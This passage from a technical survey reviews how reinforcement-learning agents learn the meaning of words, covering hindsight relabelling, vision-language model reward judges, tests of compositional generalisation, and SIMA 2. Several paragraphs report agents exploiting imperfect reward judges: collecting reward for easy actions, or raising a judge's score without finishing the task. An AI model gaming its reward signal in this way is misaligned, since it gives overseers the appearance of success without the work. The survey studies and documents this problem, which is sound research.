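where r is the reward, s′ is the next state and the maximum is over the next action a′. The episode ends with the pick-up, so the target for that step is just its reward, which is 0 under "get the red key" and 1 under "get the blue ball". This value gradually spreads back to the earlier steps. With γ at 0.99, the first of the six comes to be worth 0.99⁵, or about 0.95, under the second instruction. The images and actions are the same in both copies, so the network can only fit both targets by using the words.

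Andrychowicz and colleagues introduced this technique, Hindsight Experience Replay, in 2017 for goals such as positions in space, where the agent's final position can serve as the new goal. With language goals, however, something has to produce the sentence "get the blue ball".

In *ACTRCE* (Chan, Wu and colleagues, 2019), a teacher provides the reward. The teacher could be a person, but in the experiments a program used the simulator's records to write sentences describing what the agent had achieved. It also wrote sentences about things the agent had not achieved, paired with a negative reward. In Chaplot and colleagues' Doom world, with seven objects and a larger room, plain Q-learning succeeded 8% of the time and ACTRCE 80%. On instructions that joined two targets with "and", the figures were about 12% and 97%. Each of these figures is an average over only two training runs, but the gaps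 are large. On an easier task with five objects, plain Q-learning reached 73% and ACTRCE 83%. The ACTRCE agent learned about as well when the teacher gave advice only during the first 1% of training.

The teacher's sentence is a caption that names what the agent reached, so ACTRCE uses more explicit language supervision than a reward does.

*HIGhER* (Cideron, Seurin and colleagues, 2019) replaces the teacher with a network that learns to write the sentences. When the agent succeeds, its instruction correctly describes how the episode ended, so the ending and the instruction form a training pair for the network. The network then relabels each failed episode with its own description of how that episode ended.

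The HIGhER agent had to fetch objects described by four attributes, as in "Fetch a tiny light blue ball". The generator began relabelling after 1,000 successes. At that point it got fewer than one in five sentences completely right, but its accuracy eventually reached 78%. Plain Q-learning still had a success rate of only about 10% after five million steps. An agent with perfect relabelling from a program quickly reached 40%, and HIGhER nearly matched it.

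To see why such a poor generator still helped, Cideron and colleagues corrupted the perfect labels. When each attribute had a 50% chance of being wrong, all four attributes in a sentence were right only about 6% of the time (0.5⁴), yet the agent did 80% as well as with perfect labels. One reason is that 1.7 attributes were enough, on average, to single out an object. Some of the benefit may also have had little to do with words, since even a badly labelled episode teaches the agent to walk up to an object and pick it up.

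HIGhER helps an agent learn more from rare rewards, and it needs no captions beyond those it gets from successes. However, it still needs a program to check whether the agent has carried out each instruction. If the agent never succeeds by chance, the generator has nothing to learn from. The generator also can't produce instructions such as "do not pick the red ball". *ETHER* (2023) extends the algorithm with a language that emerges from communication between agents.

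### Goals the agent words for itself

An agent can also learn without instructions. *Language as a Cognitive Tool to Imagine Goals in Curiosity-Driven Exploration* (Colas, Karch and colleagues, 2020) introduces IMAGINE, an agent that plays in a two-dimensional world of animals, plants, furniture and supplies. At the end of each episode, a scripted partner describes what happened, for example "grasp red lion". The agent saves these sentences as goals for later episodes. It also learns its own reward function from them, treating a sentence as true of the final state if the partner said it and false if the partner left it out.

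The agent then invents new goals by swapping words. If it has heard both "grasp red lion" and "grow red lion", it treats "grasp" and "grow" as interchangeable, so from "grasp green tree" it can form "grow green tree". Fewer than half of the invented goals were achievable, and the agent spent some of its time on impossible ones, such as growing furniture.

The partner described animals growing but never described plants growing. In this world, animals grow when the agent brings them food or water, but plants grow only with water. Before the agent began to invent goals, it brought plants food and water equally often, as it did for animals. But its learned reward function already rewarded it only for bringing plants water. Once the agent started practising "grow" with plants, it gradually switched to water. As with AGILE, the agent could recognise the right outcome before it knew how to bring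 it about.

On sentences that the partner never used, the agent succeeded 76% of the time with invented goals and 51% without them. These results depended on a lot of built-in structure. The agent received a list of each object's features instead of an image, and its network processed each object separately with the same weights. With a policy network that processed the whole scene at once, success was about 15% and inventing goals did not help.

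IMAGINE receives no external reward, but its partner's sentences are paired data, which makes them explicit language supervision. The partner also had to describe each episode thoroughly, because the agent treated any known sentence the partner left out as false. When the partner gave only one true and one false description per episode, IMAGINE did about as well as an agent that had full descriptions but invented no goals. *Towards Teachable Autotelic Agents* (2021) adds that the agent can't be called fully proficient in language, because the sentences follow simple patterns. A later agent, DECSTR, sets its own goals before it learns any words.

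### Pretrained models as judges

A vision-language model has already learned from very large collections of images and text, so it can judge success without new examples. A common choice is CLIP, which turns a sentence and an image into vectors and was trained to make the vectors of matching pairs similar. *MARVL* (2026) describes the usual reward as the cosine similarity between the two,

r = (e_text · e_image) / (‖e_text‖ ‖e_image‖),

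where e_text is the vector for the instruction and e_image the vector for what the agent sees. No one has to label anything in the agent's own world, but the reward still depends on the meanings of words, which CLIP learned from captions.

Early results were encouraging. In *Vision-Language Models as a Source of Rewards* (2023), agents trained only on a vision-language model's reward also improved on the true reward. The two rewards differed, but within the training budget the true reward never fell as the model's reward rose.

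Rewards based on similarity worked poorly on harder tasks. In *The Dark Side of Rich Rewards*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2024) found that agents trained with them often did worse than agents rewarded only for exploring. "Take the red pill" and "take the blue pill" share most of their words, so their vectors can be close even though the outcomes differ. The models also gave high scores when the agent had done only half of a task or had done its parts in the wrong order. In the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, agents collected reward for easy actions, such as moving in a certain direction, instead of performing harder actions that required good timing.

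Huang and colleagues also found that rewarding failures (false positives) did more damage than leaving successes unrewarded (false negatives). This makes sense because a false positive encourages the agent to repeat a mistake, whereas it can still try again after a false negative.

Many researchers now show a larger model a video of the agent's attempt and ask whether it succeeded. Google DeepMind's SIMA 2, for example, practises on tasks that a Gemini model sets and scores. Others ask a model like this which of two images is closer to the goal and train a reward model on the answers, as Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) do in *VLM-AR3L*.

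Agents can exploit these judges too. In *From Demonstrations to Rewards*, Gumbsch, Barcellona and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated robot arm to assemble a nut, with a model's yes-or-no answer as its only reward. The reward rose during training, but the arm never completed the task. On another task, which was to put a can in its place, the judge accepted every real success but also 26.1% of the clips in which the task was unfinished.

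A false-positive rate like that matters most early on. If an agent succeeds in 5% of its attempts and the judge makes errors at this rate, the share of rewards that are genuine is

0.05 / (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.261) ≈ 0.17,

so about five rewards in six go to failures. AGILE's discriminator also made many false positives at first, but it kept training on the agent's latest behaviour and so could correct them. A frozen judge goes on making the same mistake for as long as the agent exploits it.

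Gumbsch and colleagues changed the judge's instructions without retraining it. A second model repeatedly rewrote the task description and tested each version on three demonstrations, giving far more weight to avoiding false positives than to catching successes. On the can task, false positives fell from 26.1% to zero, while the share of real successes that the judge recognised fell from 100% to 68.8%. Agents learned better from the stricter judge, and on a real robot they did about as well as with a hand-made success check. Some of the rewritten descriptions were false. One called a blue stick red, apparently because the judge classified it as red when the gripper held it. Such descriptions make the reward more accurate, but an agent that learned words from them would learn the judge's errors.

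*VLAW* (2026) describes a simpler precaution, counting an attempt as a success only if the judge assigns "yes" a probability above 0.8.

### How good the judges are now

Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026), in *RoboReward*, compared judges by using them to train a real robot arm. The arm practised two tasks with rewards from a person, from their own 8-billion-parameter judge, or from Google's Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5. These are the success rates over 20 trials:

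| Source of reward | Moving a toy monkey | Opening a drawer |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 5% | 10% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10% | 45% |
| RoboReward 8B | 50% | 80% |
| Person | 75% | 90% |

With 20 trials, the difference between 50% and 75% is only five attempts, but the gap between the two models on the first task is harder to explain by chance.

Robot datasets consist mostly of successes, so Lee and colleagues had to create failures for their judge to learn from. In the reverse of hindsight relabelling, they kept the video of a successful attempt, such as putting a pepper in a pot, and replaced the instruction with one the robot had not carried out, such as "clean the pot on the stove". They also cut videos short. Without these made-up failures, the average error of their smaller judge on a five-point scale rose from 0.845 to 1.45.

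RoboReward 8B came first of 22 models on Lee and colleagues' own benchmark, but it did much worse on another group's. *FailBench* (Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan, 2026) tested 13 judges on 2,197 attempts from 14 sources. It scored them by balanced accuracy, the average of their accuracy on successes and on failures, for which guessing scores 0.5. RoboReward 8B scored 0.62, lower than the 0.675 of the general-purpose model it was trained from. All five specialist judges scored lower than the models they were built on. The best judge, Gemini 3 Flash, scored 0.77, but the test left out some larger models.

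Chen (2026) reports a similar limit in *RoboJev*. After training on about 52,600 attempts, the RoboJev judge reached 95.2% balanced accuracy on new attempts by one familiar type of robot. With unfamiliar robots and laboratories, it ranked a random success above a random failure 89% of the time, compared with 90% for the model it started from. A specialist judge may therefore work well for the robot it was trained on but be no better than a general model elsewhere.

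In FailBench, judges mistook failures for successes more often than the reverse. In one video the robot drops an apple on the way to a bowl, yet the judge's written reasoning described the apple as clearly visible in the bowl. Accuracy depended mainly on what the judge had to see, and no model scored above 0.60 on assembly tasks where success depends on whether parts have made contact. Navasardyan and colleagues looked through the errors informally and found that judges mostly detected when a robot had handled the wrong object or one of the wrong colour, but mostly missed slipped grasps and misplaced objects. If a proper count confirms this, these judges are better suited to teaching a robot which object "the red cup" refers to than to teaching it how to pick the cup up.

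## Testing whether words carry over to new combinations

An agent can earn full reward in training without learning separate words, even if the reward is always correct. An agent that fetches red balls, blue balls and blue ladders on command may know what "red", "blue", "ball" and "ladder" mean, or it may have memorised three phrases and the object that goes with each. Only an agent that knows the words can be expected to pick the right object when the instruction is "red ladder". Researchers therefore keep some phrases out of training and test the agent on them later. Success is evidence of compositional generalisation, the correct handling of new combinations of familiar words.

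### Ruling out choice by elimination

Giving an agent a new phrase is not enough to test whether it can combine words it knows, because it may find the right object by elimination. Suppose the agent is told to find the "red ladder", a phrase held out of training, in a room with a red ladder and a blue ball. If it has memorised "blue ball", it can pick the ladder just because the ball already goes with another phrase. Hermann and colleagues prevented this by putting two objects in each test room that both matched held-out phrases. They also kept such objects out of the training rooms, where the agent might have got used to them as distractors.

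Hermann and colleagues gave their agent four tests. In the first, they trained it on single words for 40 shapes and 13 colours, along with most of the two-word phrases that combine them. The agent also understood the phrases held out of training. In the second, they removed the single words from training, so the agent had to work out from whole phrases what "blue" and "ladder" each contributed. It still understood the held-out phrases, and it needed fewer training episodes than in the first test. The researchers explain that a two-word phrase carries more information per episode.

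The study describes its held-out set inconsistently. The text excludes phrases "containing" any of five shapes (ice lolly, ladder, mug, pencil, suitcase) or any of four colours (red, magenta, grey, purple) from training, while a figure caption gives the held-out share as about 10%. The appendix lists 40 shapes and 13 colours, which make 520 phrases. Taken literally, the text leaves 35 × 9 = 315 phrases for training and holds out 205, or 39%. If only phrases that join a listed shape with a listed colour are excluded, the test set has 5 × 4 = 20 phrases, or about 4%. The second test makes sense only on this reading, because otherwise the agent would never have encountered "red" or "ladder" before the test. The held-out set was therefore almost certainly 20 phrases. The 10% may be based on a shorter list of 16 shapes that appears elsewhere in the study, since 20 of 16 × 13 phrases is 9.6%, but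 this is a guess.

With 20 test phrases, an agent could score well while understanding only one word of each. If the program drew the distractor at random from the other 19 objects, 16 of them would differ from the target in shape. An agent that knew the shape words and ignored colour would then succeed

16/19 + ½ × 3/19 ≈ 92%

of the time. A stricter test needs distractors that share a colour or a shape with the target.

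The other two tests used comparisons. The agent learned "larger" and "smaller" from pairs of objects in ten shapes and applied the words almost perfectly to five new shapes. It learned "lighter" and "darker" from seven colours, and on four new colours it did clearly better than chance but made mistakes. Hermann and colleagues suggest that a few colours are not enough to infer how people's idea of "darker" maps onto pixel values. Size is probably easier because the larger of two equally distant objects with the same shape covers more of the image, whatever the shape is.

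### Variety and point of view

*Environmental drivers of systematicity and generalisation in a situated agent* (Hill, Lampinen and colleagues, 2019) reports a stricter test, in which distractor objects could match the target's colour or its shape, so the agent needed both words. In a 3D room, the agent chose correctly 97% of the time on phrases held out of training, such as "red hat".

They then tested verbs. An agent learned to find every object in a set but to lift only some of them. When told to lift one of the others, it succeeded almost every time. Another agent learned to lift every object but to put only some of them on a bed or a tray, and it put the rest in the right place more than 90% of the time. Hill and colleagues point out that lifting in this simulator hardly depends on an object's shape, so "lift" was easier to extend to new objects than it would be for a real robot hand.

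The agent had more trouble with negation. It received an instruction such as "find something that is not a box" in a room with a box and one other object. Hill and colleagues trained agents on negated instructions for 6, 40 or 100 words, then tested them on negated instructions with new words. Accuracy was 40%, 60% and 78% respectively, where guessing would give 50%. The agent trained on 6 words therefore usually went to the object it should have avoided. Hill and colleagues suspect that it had learned "not a box" as a name for the other objects in its small training set, which would not help with a new word.

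The kind of world also mattered, even with the same task and words. Hill and colleagues trained agents to put three objects on a bed and then tested them on seven others. The agents succeeded 40% of the time in a flat grid seen from above and 63% of the time in a 3D room. When the grid view moved with the agent and kept it in the centre, success rose to 60%. This view also hid part of the room, which might have helped by forcing the agent to use its memory better. But when the researchers enlarged the window until the whole room was always visible, success was 64%. So the benefit seems to come from a view that stays fixed relative to the agent's body.

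A moving agent also sees each object from many angles. Hill and colleagues compared their agent with a classifier that had almost the same network but saw only the first image of each episode and answered "left" or "right". On new colour-shape phrases, the classifier was right 80% of the time and the agent 100%, though the classifier had reached only 95% even on its training phrases. Hill and colleagues describe the agent's extra views as a form of data augmentation, which is plausible. But the agent could also walk closer to the objects during the test, so better learning may not explain the whole gap.

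Finally, they asked whether language itself taught the agent to treat colour and shape as separate. In a grid with two kinds of object, agents earned a reward for each object of the correct kind. One agent had instructions, while the other had to discover the correct kind from its first reward. On new combinations of colour and shape, the performance of both agents dropped by about the same amount. Hill and colleagues call this inconclusive, but it suggests that some of what looks like understanding of how words combine may come from perception rather than language.

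### A robot arm with forty commands

Variety had a similar effect in *Development of Compositionality and Generalization through Interactive Learning of Language and Action of Robots* (Vijayaraghavan, Queißer and colleagues, 2024; published in *Science Robotics* in 2025). The researchers recorded a robot arm handling blocks of five colours in eight ways, giving 40 combinations such as "grasp red" and "put green on blue". They then trained a network on the recordings and matching sentences, using supervised learning with no reward.

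The network learned to predict the camera image, the arm's joint angles and the words. Each sentence had a short code, and training made this code more similar to one that the network computed from the movement. To plan an action, the network searched for internal states whose predictions fitted the requested sentence.

With 32 of the 40 combinations in training, the network's errors on the other eight were only a little larger than its errors on familiar sentences with blocks in new places. Training on smaller vocabularies made it worse at new combinations but had little effect on how it handled new positions. When it failed, it usually planned a sensible movement for the wrong colour or carried out the wrong action. Variety may have helped because the sentence codes for "grasp", "move left" and the other actions formed nearly the same layout for every colour in the larger vocabularies,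 so the network could fill in a missing combination from its neighbours. In the smaller ones, the layout differed from colour to colour.

The share of combinations in training mattered too. For the two larger vocabularies, 60% was enough and 40% was not. Vijayaraghavan and colleagues hope that the experience a learner needs grows with the sum of the numbers of nouns and verbs instead of their product. For a language with 100 nouns, 100 verbs and 100 adverbs, the sum is 300 and the product is a million. Their results so far fit either a fixed multiple of the sum or a fixed share of the product. With 5 nouns and 8 verbs (sum 13, product 40), 24 combinations were enough and 16 were too few. With 5 nouns and 6 verbs (sum 11, product 30), 18 were enough and 12 were too few.

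The researchers compared predicted movements with recorded ones, but the robot never carried out these plans. One plan took several minutes to compute, and the researchers warn that an error of one pixel in the small camera image could put the gripper several centimetres off.

### What it costs to learn a combinable language

An agent that reuses words should also need fewer examples as its language grows. *BabyAI*, a set of 19 tasks in a grid world by Chevalier-Boisvert, Bahdanau and colleagues (2018), measures how many examples an agent needs. Its simplified English allows about 2.5 × 10¹⁹ instructions, so training can cover almost none of them. A programmed teacher can demonstrate any task. The table shows how much training an agent needed to reach 99% success on four single-room tasks.

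| Task | Demonstrations | Reinforcement-learning episodes |
|---|---|---|
| Go to the red ball among grey boxes | 8,000–12,000 | 16,000–17,000 |
| Go to the red ball among varied objects | 50,000–62,000 | 261,000–334,000 |
| Go to whichever object the instruction names | 149,000–193,000 | 903,000–1,114,000 |
| Put one named object next to another | 245,000–323,000 | 2.2–2.7 million |

The first two tasks always have the same target, so an agent can solve them without understanding any words. Making the target depend on the instruction roughly tripled the amount of training data needed for both imitation and reinforcement learning. Chevalier-Boisvert and colleagues estimate that learning would have to become at least a thousand times more efficient before a person could realistically teach the agent.

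Only some kinds of earlier training helped. An agent that had already learned to go to named objects needed 71,000 to 89,000 demonstrations to learn to pick up objects described by location, compared with 204,000 to 241,000 without that training. It also learned faster to go to named objects in a maze. Practising only in mazes with a single object, where the agent could ignore the instruction, did not speed up learning on this maze task. As in the word-learning experiment by Hermann and colleagues, the benefit may have come from knowing words or from practice at telling objects apart.

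Chevalier-Boisvert and colleagues saved more demonstrations by having the teacher demonstrate only tasks that the agent had just failed. The easiest level then took fewer than 2,000 demonstrations. Even with a million, however, the agent completed only 77% of missions on the hardest level, which combines all the skills. *BabyAI 1.1* (Hui, Chevalier-Boisvert and colleagues, 2020) raised this to 90.4% with three small changes to the network.

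### Learning a name from one exposure

All these agents learned words over many episodes. In *Grounded Language Learning Fast and Slow*, Hill and colleagues instead trained an agent to learn names within a single episode. The agent first explores a room with three objects. When it looks closely at one, it receives a sentence such as "This is a dax". The program then moves everything and gives an instruction naming one of the objects. Because the program reassigns the nonsense names in each episode, the agent can't rely on names from earlier episodes and has to learn how to remember the ones it has just met.

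Success depended on how the agent's memory worked. An agent with only an LSTM averaged 61%, where guessing would give 33%, and its results varied widely between training runs. Hill and colleagues therefore designed a memory that stores the words and the image from each moment as separate parts of one entry. When an instruction contains the word "dax", the agent can look up entries with similar words and retrieve the images stored with them. This agent reached 98%. An agent with a Transformer, a network that can learn to look up its past observations in the same way, also reached 98%. When the memory held only 100 steps, about the length of an episode, the Transformer agent fell to 73%, while the agent with Hill and colleagues' memory stayed at 98%.

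With reward alone, all these agents did no better than guessing. The figures above come from agents that also trained on an auxiliary objective, reconstructing the current image and words from their internal state. Reconstructing the words is explicit language supervision, and so are the naming sentences. The agents trained for a billion steps, and a single exposure is enough only after this extensive practice.

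An agent that had practised on 20 objects learned names for new objects almost as well as for those 20. Its skill extended less well to new kinds of episode. After training with three objects at a time, it was right about 70% of the time with five and 50% with eight, where guessing would give 20% and 12.5%. It scored 55% when it had to apply a new name to a different object of the same category, and 88% when it had practised this during training. It also did better when it could retrieve several views of an object instead of one, which agrees with the earlier finding about moving agents. Results were weaker in a second simulator, where only two of five training runs with the new memory mastered the task.

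To put the dax on the bed, the agent had to combine a new name with words it had learned slowly. Its accuracy was nearly perfect if it had practised putting newly named objects somewhere. If it had only practised lifting them, it was less accurate but still well above chance.

### Working out what a manual refers to

The agents described so far received either instructions or names for what they were looking at. In *Grounding Language to Entities and Dynamics for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, Wang and Narasimhan (2021) instead gave their agent a manual that people had written in their own words. In their game, *Messenger*, the agent has to collect a message and deliver it to a goal without touching an enemy. Twelve kinds of character and object can fill these three roles. Two games can look identical on screen but assign the roles differently, and only the manual identifies which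 character or object has each role.

The agent initially has no idea which symbol on the screen the word "mage" refers to. In some games it could find out by counting, because the mage's symbol is the only one that always appears alongside that word. To prevent this, Wang and Narasimhan made some groups of symbols always appear together. If the mage, the orb and the sword form such a group, every word in the manual occurs equally often with all three symbols. The agent can then match the words to the symbols only by learning from what happens when it plays.

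Their network, EMMA, turns each sentence z of the manual into a key k_z, which serves to match names, and a value v_z, which carries what the sentence says about the role. Each symbol e on the screen has a query q_e. The network represents the symbol as

x_e = Σ_z γ_z v_z, with γ = softmax(q_e · k_z / √d),

where d is the length of the vectors. The softmax turns the matches into weights that add up to 1, so x_e is mostly the value of the best-matching sentence. The policy receives x_e in place of the symbol's identity. If the agent treats the mage as the goal because it has matched the mage's symbol to the wrong sentence, it may lose the game, and training weakens that match. Roles change between games but names don't, so only matching by name keeps earning reward.

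In training, each character or object played two of the three roles. The test games gave it the third, so an agent that had learned to treat the mage as harmless would walk into it when it was an enemy. EMMA won up to 79% of these games, and 75% when the manual contained an extra, irrelevant description. The reward didn't depend on the manual's text, so it was not explicit language supervision. But EMMA read the manual through BERT, a language model already trained on large amounts of text, so playing taught it only how that text related to the game. EMMA's design also helps, because its policy receives each symbol's role instead of its identity and can apply what it has learned about enemies to any symbol.

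### Which combinations still fail

*A Benchmark for Systematic Generalization in Grounded Language Understanding*, by Ruis, Andreas and colleagues (2020), introduces gSCAN, which tests several kinds of novelty separately. A network receives a command and a symbolic map of a grid and must output the exact sequence of actions. It learns from more than 300,000 demonstrations, not from reward. The original network used LSTMs. In *Systematic Generalization on gSCAN*, Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2021) tried a Transformer in which the words and the map can influence each other's representations.

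| What is new in the test | Ruis and colleagues | Qiu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Only the layout | 98% | 100% |
| Referring to a yellow square by its colour | 55% | 100% |
| A red square as the target | 24% | 99% |
| Calling a medium-sized circle "small" because the others are larger | 35% | 99% |
| Pushing a heavy square after only pulling it | 93% | 100% |
| A target to the south-west | 0% | 0% |
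| "Cautiously", after one example | 0% | 0% |
| "Pull" together with "while spinning" | 23% | 22% |

The original network's 35% on "small" overstates how well it learned the word. Whenever the command also gave a colour, the map held exactly two circles of that colour, and the network chose correctly 53% of the time, which is about chance. Its scores on yellow and red squares varied widely between training runs.

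The Transformer solved every test where the difficulty was identifying an object or knowing its weight. The remaining failures had more to do with producing the actions. In the two adverb tests, it reached the right place in 98% and 88% of cases but didn't move there in the right manner. Pulling while spinning required it to combine two patterns that it had seen more than 60,000 times each, but never together. For targets to the south-west, the original network attended to the correct square, but often walked all the way west or all the way south and then stopped. It also got only 2% of cases right when the correct sequence was longer than any in training.

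More examples did not help much with "cautiously", which means looking both ways before each step. After 50 examples, the original network was right less than 5% of the time. Hill and colleagues' agent learned "dax" from one exposure, but it had spent its whole training learning new names. Networks trained on gSCAN get no such practice with adverbs. The tasks also differ because a name only has to select an object, while an adverb changes the whole sequence of actions.

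In these studies, agents have repeatedly applied colour and shape words to new pairings and familiar verbs to new objects, provided the training was varied enough or the network suited the task. Size comparisons have carried over in the DeepMind room and, with networks later than the original, in gSCAN. Agents have handled negation better as their vocabulary grew, but still unreliably. They have mostly failed on new directions, new combinations of manner and action, and longer sequences. EMMA's success with new roles is one of the easier cases, because the agent already knew how to avoid an enemy and only had to recognise which symbol was one.

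Even success at identifying objects can depend on details of the network. Qiu and colleagues added commands such as "a blue square north of a red circle" and left some spatial relations out of training. When the target was south-west of the other object, their Transformer got 50% right and the older LSTM network got 82%. Removing the links between words and map raised the Transformer's score to 87% but made it worse at recognising new colour-shape pairs, and no version was best at everything. On most of the original tests, the Transformer's accuracy also fell sharply when it had less than about 40% of the 360,000 training examples.

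Designers can also build the ability to recombine parts into the system. *Ground-Compose-Reinforce* (Li et al., 2025) describes tasks with reward machines, which break a task into steps and track which ones are complete. With 350 labelled recordings, the system produced behaviours absent from its pretraining, while approaches without this structure failed. The start-up Physical Intelligence relies on varied training instead. According to The Decoder's *Physical Intelligence shows robot model with LLM-like generalization, flaws included*, the company sees early signs of "compositional generalization" in its robot model π0.7, which builds on a pretrained language model. Such a model is harder to test with held-out phrases, because its pretraining may have included many of the combinations.

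## Agents built on pretrained models, and when they ignore the instruction

DeepMind's 2017 agents had to learn every word in simulated rooms. Most current agents start from a network that has already learned from huge collections of text, and usually images, so they mainly have to learn how to act. They also handle new instructions far better. But some robot models that complete more than 90% of the tasks in a standard benchmark make little use of the instruction. Others use it, but go to where the named object used to be instead of where it is.

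### Borrowing word meanings from text

Programs that write instructions usually use only a few fixed phrasings. In *Human Instruction-Following with Deep Reinforcement Learning via Transfer-Learning from Text* (2020), Hill, Mokrá and colleagues trained agents on sentences such as "Put a mug on the tray" and tested them on instructions that people typed, such as "place the mug in a container". The agents acted in a simulated 3D room and earned a reward of 1 for putting the right object in the right place.

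The best agents processed every instruction with BERT, which had learned from text alone to give similar vectors to words that people use in similar contexts. Suppose rewards have trained the rest of the network to pick up a mug when it receives BERT's vectors for "mug". The vectors for "cup" are close to these, so the network responds to them in much the same way, although no reward depended on "cup". The connection between word and object still comes from reward, and BERT extends it to words that were missing from the agent's training. Hill and colleagues kept BERT's weights fixed because tuning them would have overfitted them to the phrasing of the program-generated instructions.

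In the main task, the agent had to put one of three movable objects on a bed or a tray. The program's instructions used 19 different words, while people's instructions used 180. Every agent in the table succeeded on at least 97% of the program's instructions. An agent that put objects down at random would succeed 17% of the time.

| How the agent reads the instruction | Both nouns replaced by synonyms | Instructions people typed |
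|---|---|---|
| Whole words, no pretraining | 3% | 36% |
| Pieces of words, no pretraining, typing errors in training | 13% | 56% |
| BERT, vectors averaged | 57% | 49% |
| BERT, extra learned layer, typing errors in training | 70% | 70% |
| Human players | – | 69% |

Pretraining accounted for most of the difference in performance on synonyms. With typed instructions, misspellings such as "Keep the cup in atub" were a large part of the difficulty. Hill and colleagues prepared some agents for these by replacing 1% of the letters in the training instructions with letters from neighbouring keys. One of these agents had no pretraining and still did better than plain BERT. The human figure comes from a short trial with five people, whose failures were partly due to unclear instructions, such as "Put a toy on the bed" when several of the objects might be toys.

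### A language model that chooses the actions

Carta, Romac and colleagues (2023), in *Grounding Large Language Models in Interactive Environments with Online Reinforcement Learning*, made the language model itself the policy. Their method, GLAM, puts Flan-T5, a model with 780 million parameters, in a version of the BabyAI grid world that describes the agent's surroundings in sentences. The model receives a prompt with the possible actions, the goal, and the last three descriptions. The probability it gives to an action a, made up of the words w₁, w₂ and so on, is

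P(a | prompt) = ∏ⱼ P(wⱼ | prompt, w₁ … wⱼ₋₁).

For "turn left", this is the probability of "turn" multiplied by the probability that "left" comes next. GLAM rescales the values for the six actions so that they add up to 1, then picks an action at random according to these probabilities. It uses the rewards to train the whole model with PPO, an actor-critic algorithm that limits how much each update can change the policy.

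The GLAM agent succeeded 80% of the time after 250,000 steps on a mixture of tasks such as fetching objects and unlocking doors. After 1.5 million steps, a conventional agent for text games and a version of GLAM that kept only the pretrained word embeddings were both still below 20%. An agent that received the grid as symbols, which are easier to learn from than sentences, almost reached 40%.

Pretraining sped up the agent's early learning but did not make it robust to new wording. When Carta and colleagues replaced the names of the actions with synonyms, such as "move ahead" for "go forward", success fell to 12%. In French, the agent succeeded only 2% of the time on the simplest task, compared with 30% for random actions, although Flan-T5 can translate simple sentences. One possible reason is that GLAM changes all the model's weights, whereas Hill and colleagues left BERT's unchanged. However,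 the two results aren't directly comparable, because Hill and colleagues renamed objects and Carta and colleagues renamed the agent's actions.

The agent coped better with invented object names, such as "faze dax", which lowered its success by 13%. But such names are easier to handle in a world made of text. If the goal is to go to the faze dax and the description mentions a faze dax two steps ahead, the agent only has to match the two phrases. An agent with a camera would have to find out what a faze dax looks like.

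### SIMA 2

Developers now usually build agents with cameras as vision-language-action models (VLAs), which are pretrained vision-language models trained further to output actions. Google DeepMind's SIMA 2 is a VLA for video games. Its predecessor, SIMA 1, had pretrained vision but learned language from scratch, so it learned only the words that occurred in its annotated gameplay. SIMA 2 instead starts from Gemini Flash-Lite, a small, fast version of Google's Gemini model (SIMA Team, 2025). The agent receives the same picture as a human player and writes text that a program converts into key presses and mouse movements.

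Most of its training data came from people playing games. Some played freely and described their actions afterwards. Others worked in pairs, with one person giving live instructions and the other carrying them out. Gemini Pro added written reasoning and dialogue to a small set of good recordings. The developers mixed all this with Gemini's ordinary pretraining data so that the agent would keep the original model's abilities. They then trained the agent further by RL on tasks, each with a starting point, an instruction and a program to check success.

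SiliconANGLE's *Google DeepMind’s SIMA 2 agent learns to think and act* (2025) reports completion rates of 65% for SIMA 2, 31% for SIMA 1 and 71% for human players. Google DeepMind's announcement, *SIMA 2* (2025), notes that the SIMA 1 figure comes from a new and much harder set of tasks. The human players had played these games before, but some tasks had time limits as short as three seconds, and people did better when the researchers removed the limits.

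Without the extra training, Gemini Flash-Lite completed only 3.2% of the automatically scored tasks, and the larger Gemini Pro completed 7.0%, even after the researchers had refined the prompts. The SIMA Team concludes that pretraining on text and images does not by itself produce competent action. However, these figures are weak evidence of how well the models understand words, because a model may recognise a campfire and still press the wrong keys to reach it.

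Pretrained word knowledge helps most clearly in unfamiliar situations. When a user asks for the house "colored like a ripe tomato", SIMA 2 identifies the red house and walks to it. It also follows instructions in French, German and Mandarin, although all its gameplay data was in English. GLAM failed in French, and SIMA 2 may have done better partly because its developers kept pretraining data in the training mixture.

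SIMA 1 and SIMA 2 were also tested on two games left out of training. These were ASKA, a Viking survival game that first became available in 2024, and MineDojo, a set of Minecraft tasks. SIMA 2 beat SIMA 1 by more than ten percentage points in each. SIMA 2 managed 26 of the 50 kinds of Minecraft task, while SIMA 1 managed only two. Each kind had 15 starting configurations, so this does not mean that SIMA 2 succeeded half the time. On a smaller set of tasks, people who knew other video games but not these two succeeded on about 32% of first attempts in ASKA and 19% in MineDojo. ASKA is the better test of transfer, because Gemini probably learned from the large amount of Minecraft material on the internet.

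SIMA 2 can also practise in a new game without further human demonstrations. One Gemini model sets a task based on the current situation, SIMA 2 attempts it, and another Gemini model scores a video of the attempt from 0 to 100, with scores above 50 counting as success. SIMA 2 then trains on the scored attempts. At first it succeeded on fewer than a quarter of a fixed set of ASKA tasks. After several rounds it succeeded on all of them, and its average score was higher than that of experienced players.

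The model that gave these final scores had also supplied the training signal, so some of the gain could have come from the agent learning to match that model's scoring. More convincingly, when people instructed the improved agent through the opening stages of ASKA, it got much further than the original SIMA 2 and built a shelter within an hour. In another experiment, SIMA 2 practised in artificial city scenes and then improved on most tasks in natural landscapes. All of this training still depends on explicit language supervision, since Gemini sets and scores the tasks.

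### The same approach in robots

*Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) describes a similar division of labour in the robot models that Google DeepMind released in July 2026. A reasoning model called Gemini Robotics ER 2 talks to people, plans the steps of a task and keeps track of progress. A VLA called Gemini Robotics 2 turns each step into movement. In one demonstration, a humanoid robot told to "put the watering can into the green bin in the bottom shelf" walks to a table, picks up the can and carries it to the shelves. A smaller version of the VLA can adapt to a new two-armed robot in a few hours, typically with fewer than 200 examples.

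The announcement contains demonstrations but no success rates, and a demonstration like this can't show how much the words contributed. If the watering can is the only loose object and the green bin is the only container with room for it, a robot could complete the task correctly without the instruction. The reasoning model doesn't remove this problem, because however well it interprets a request, the VLA still has to act on the step it receives.

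### How little it can cost to ignore the words

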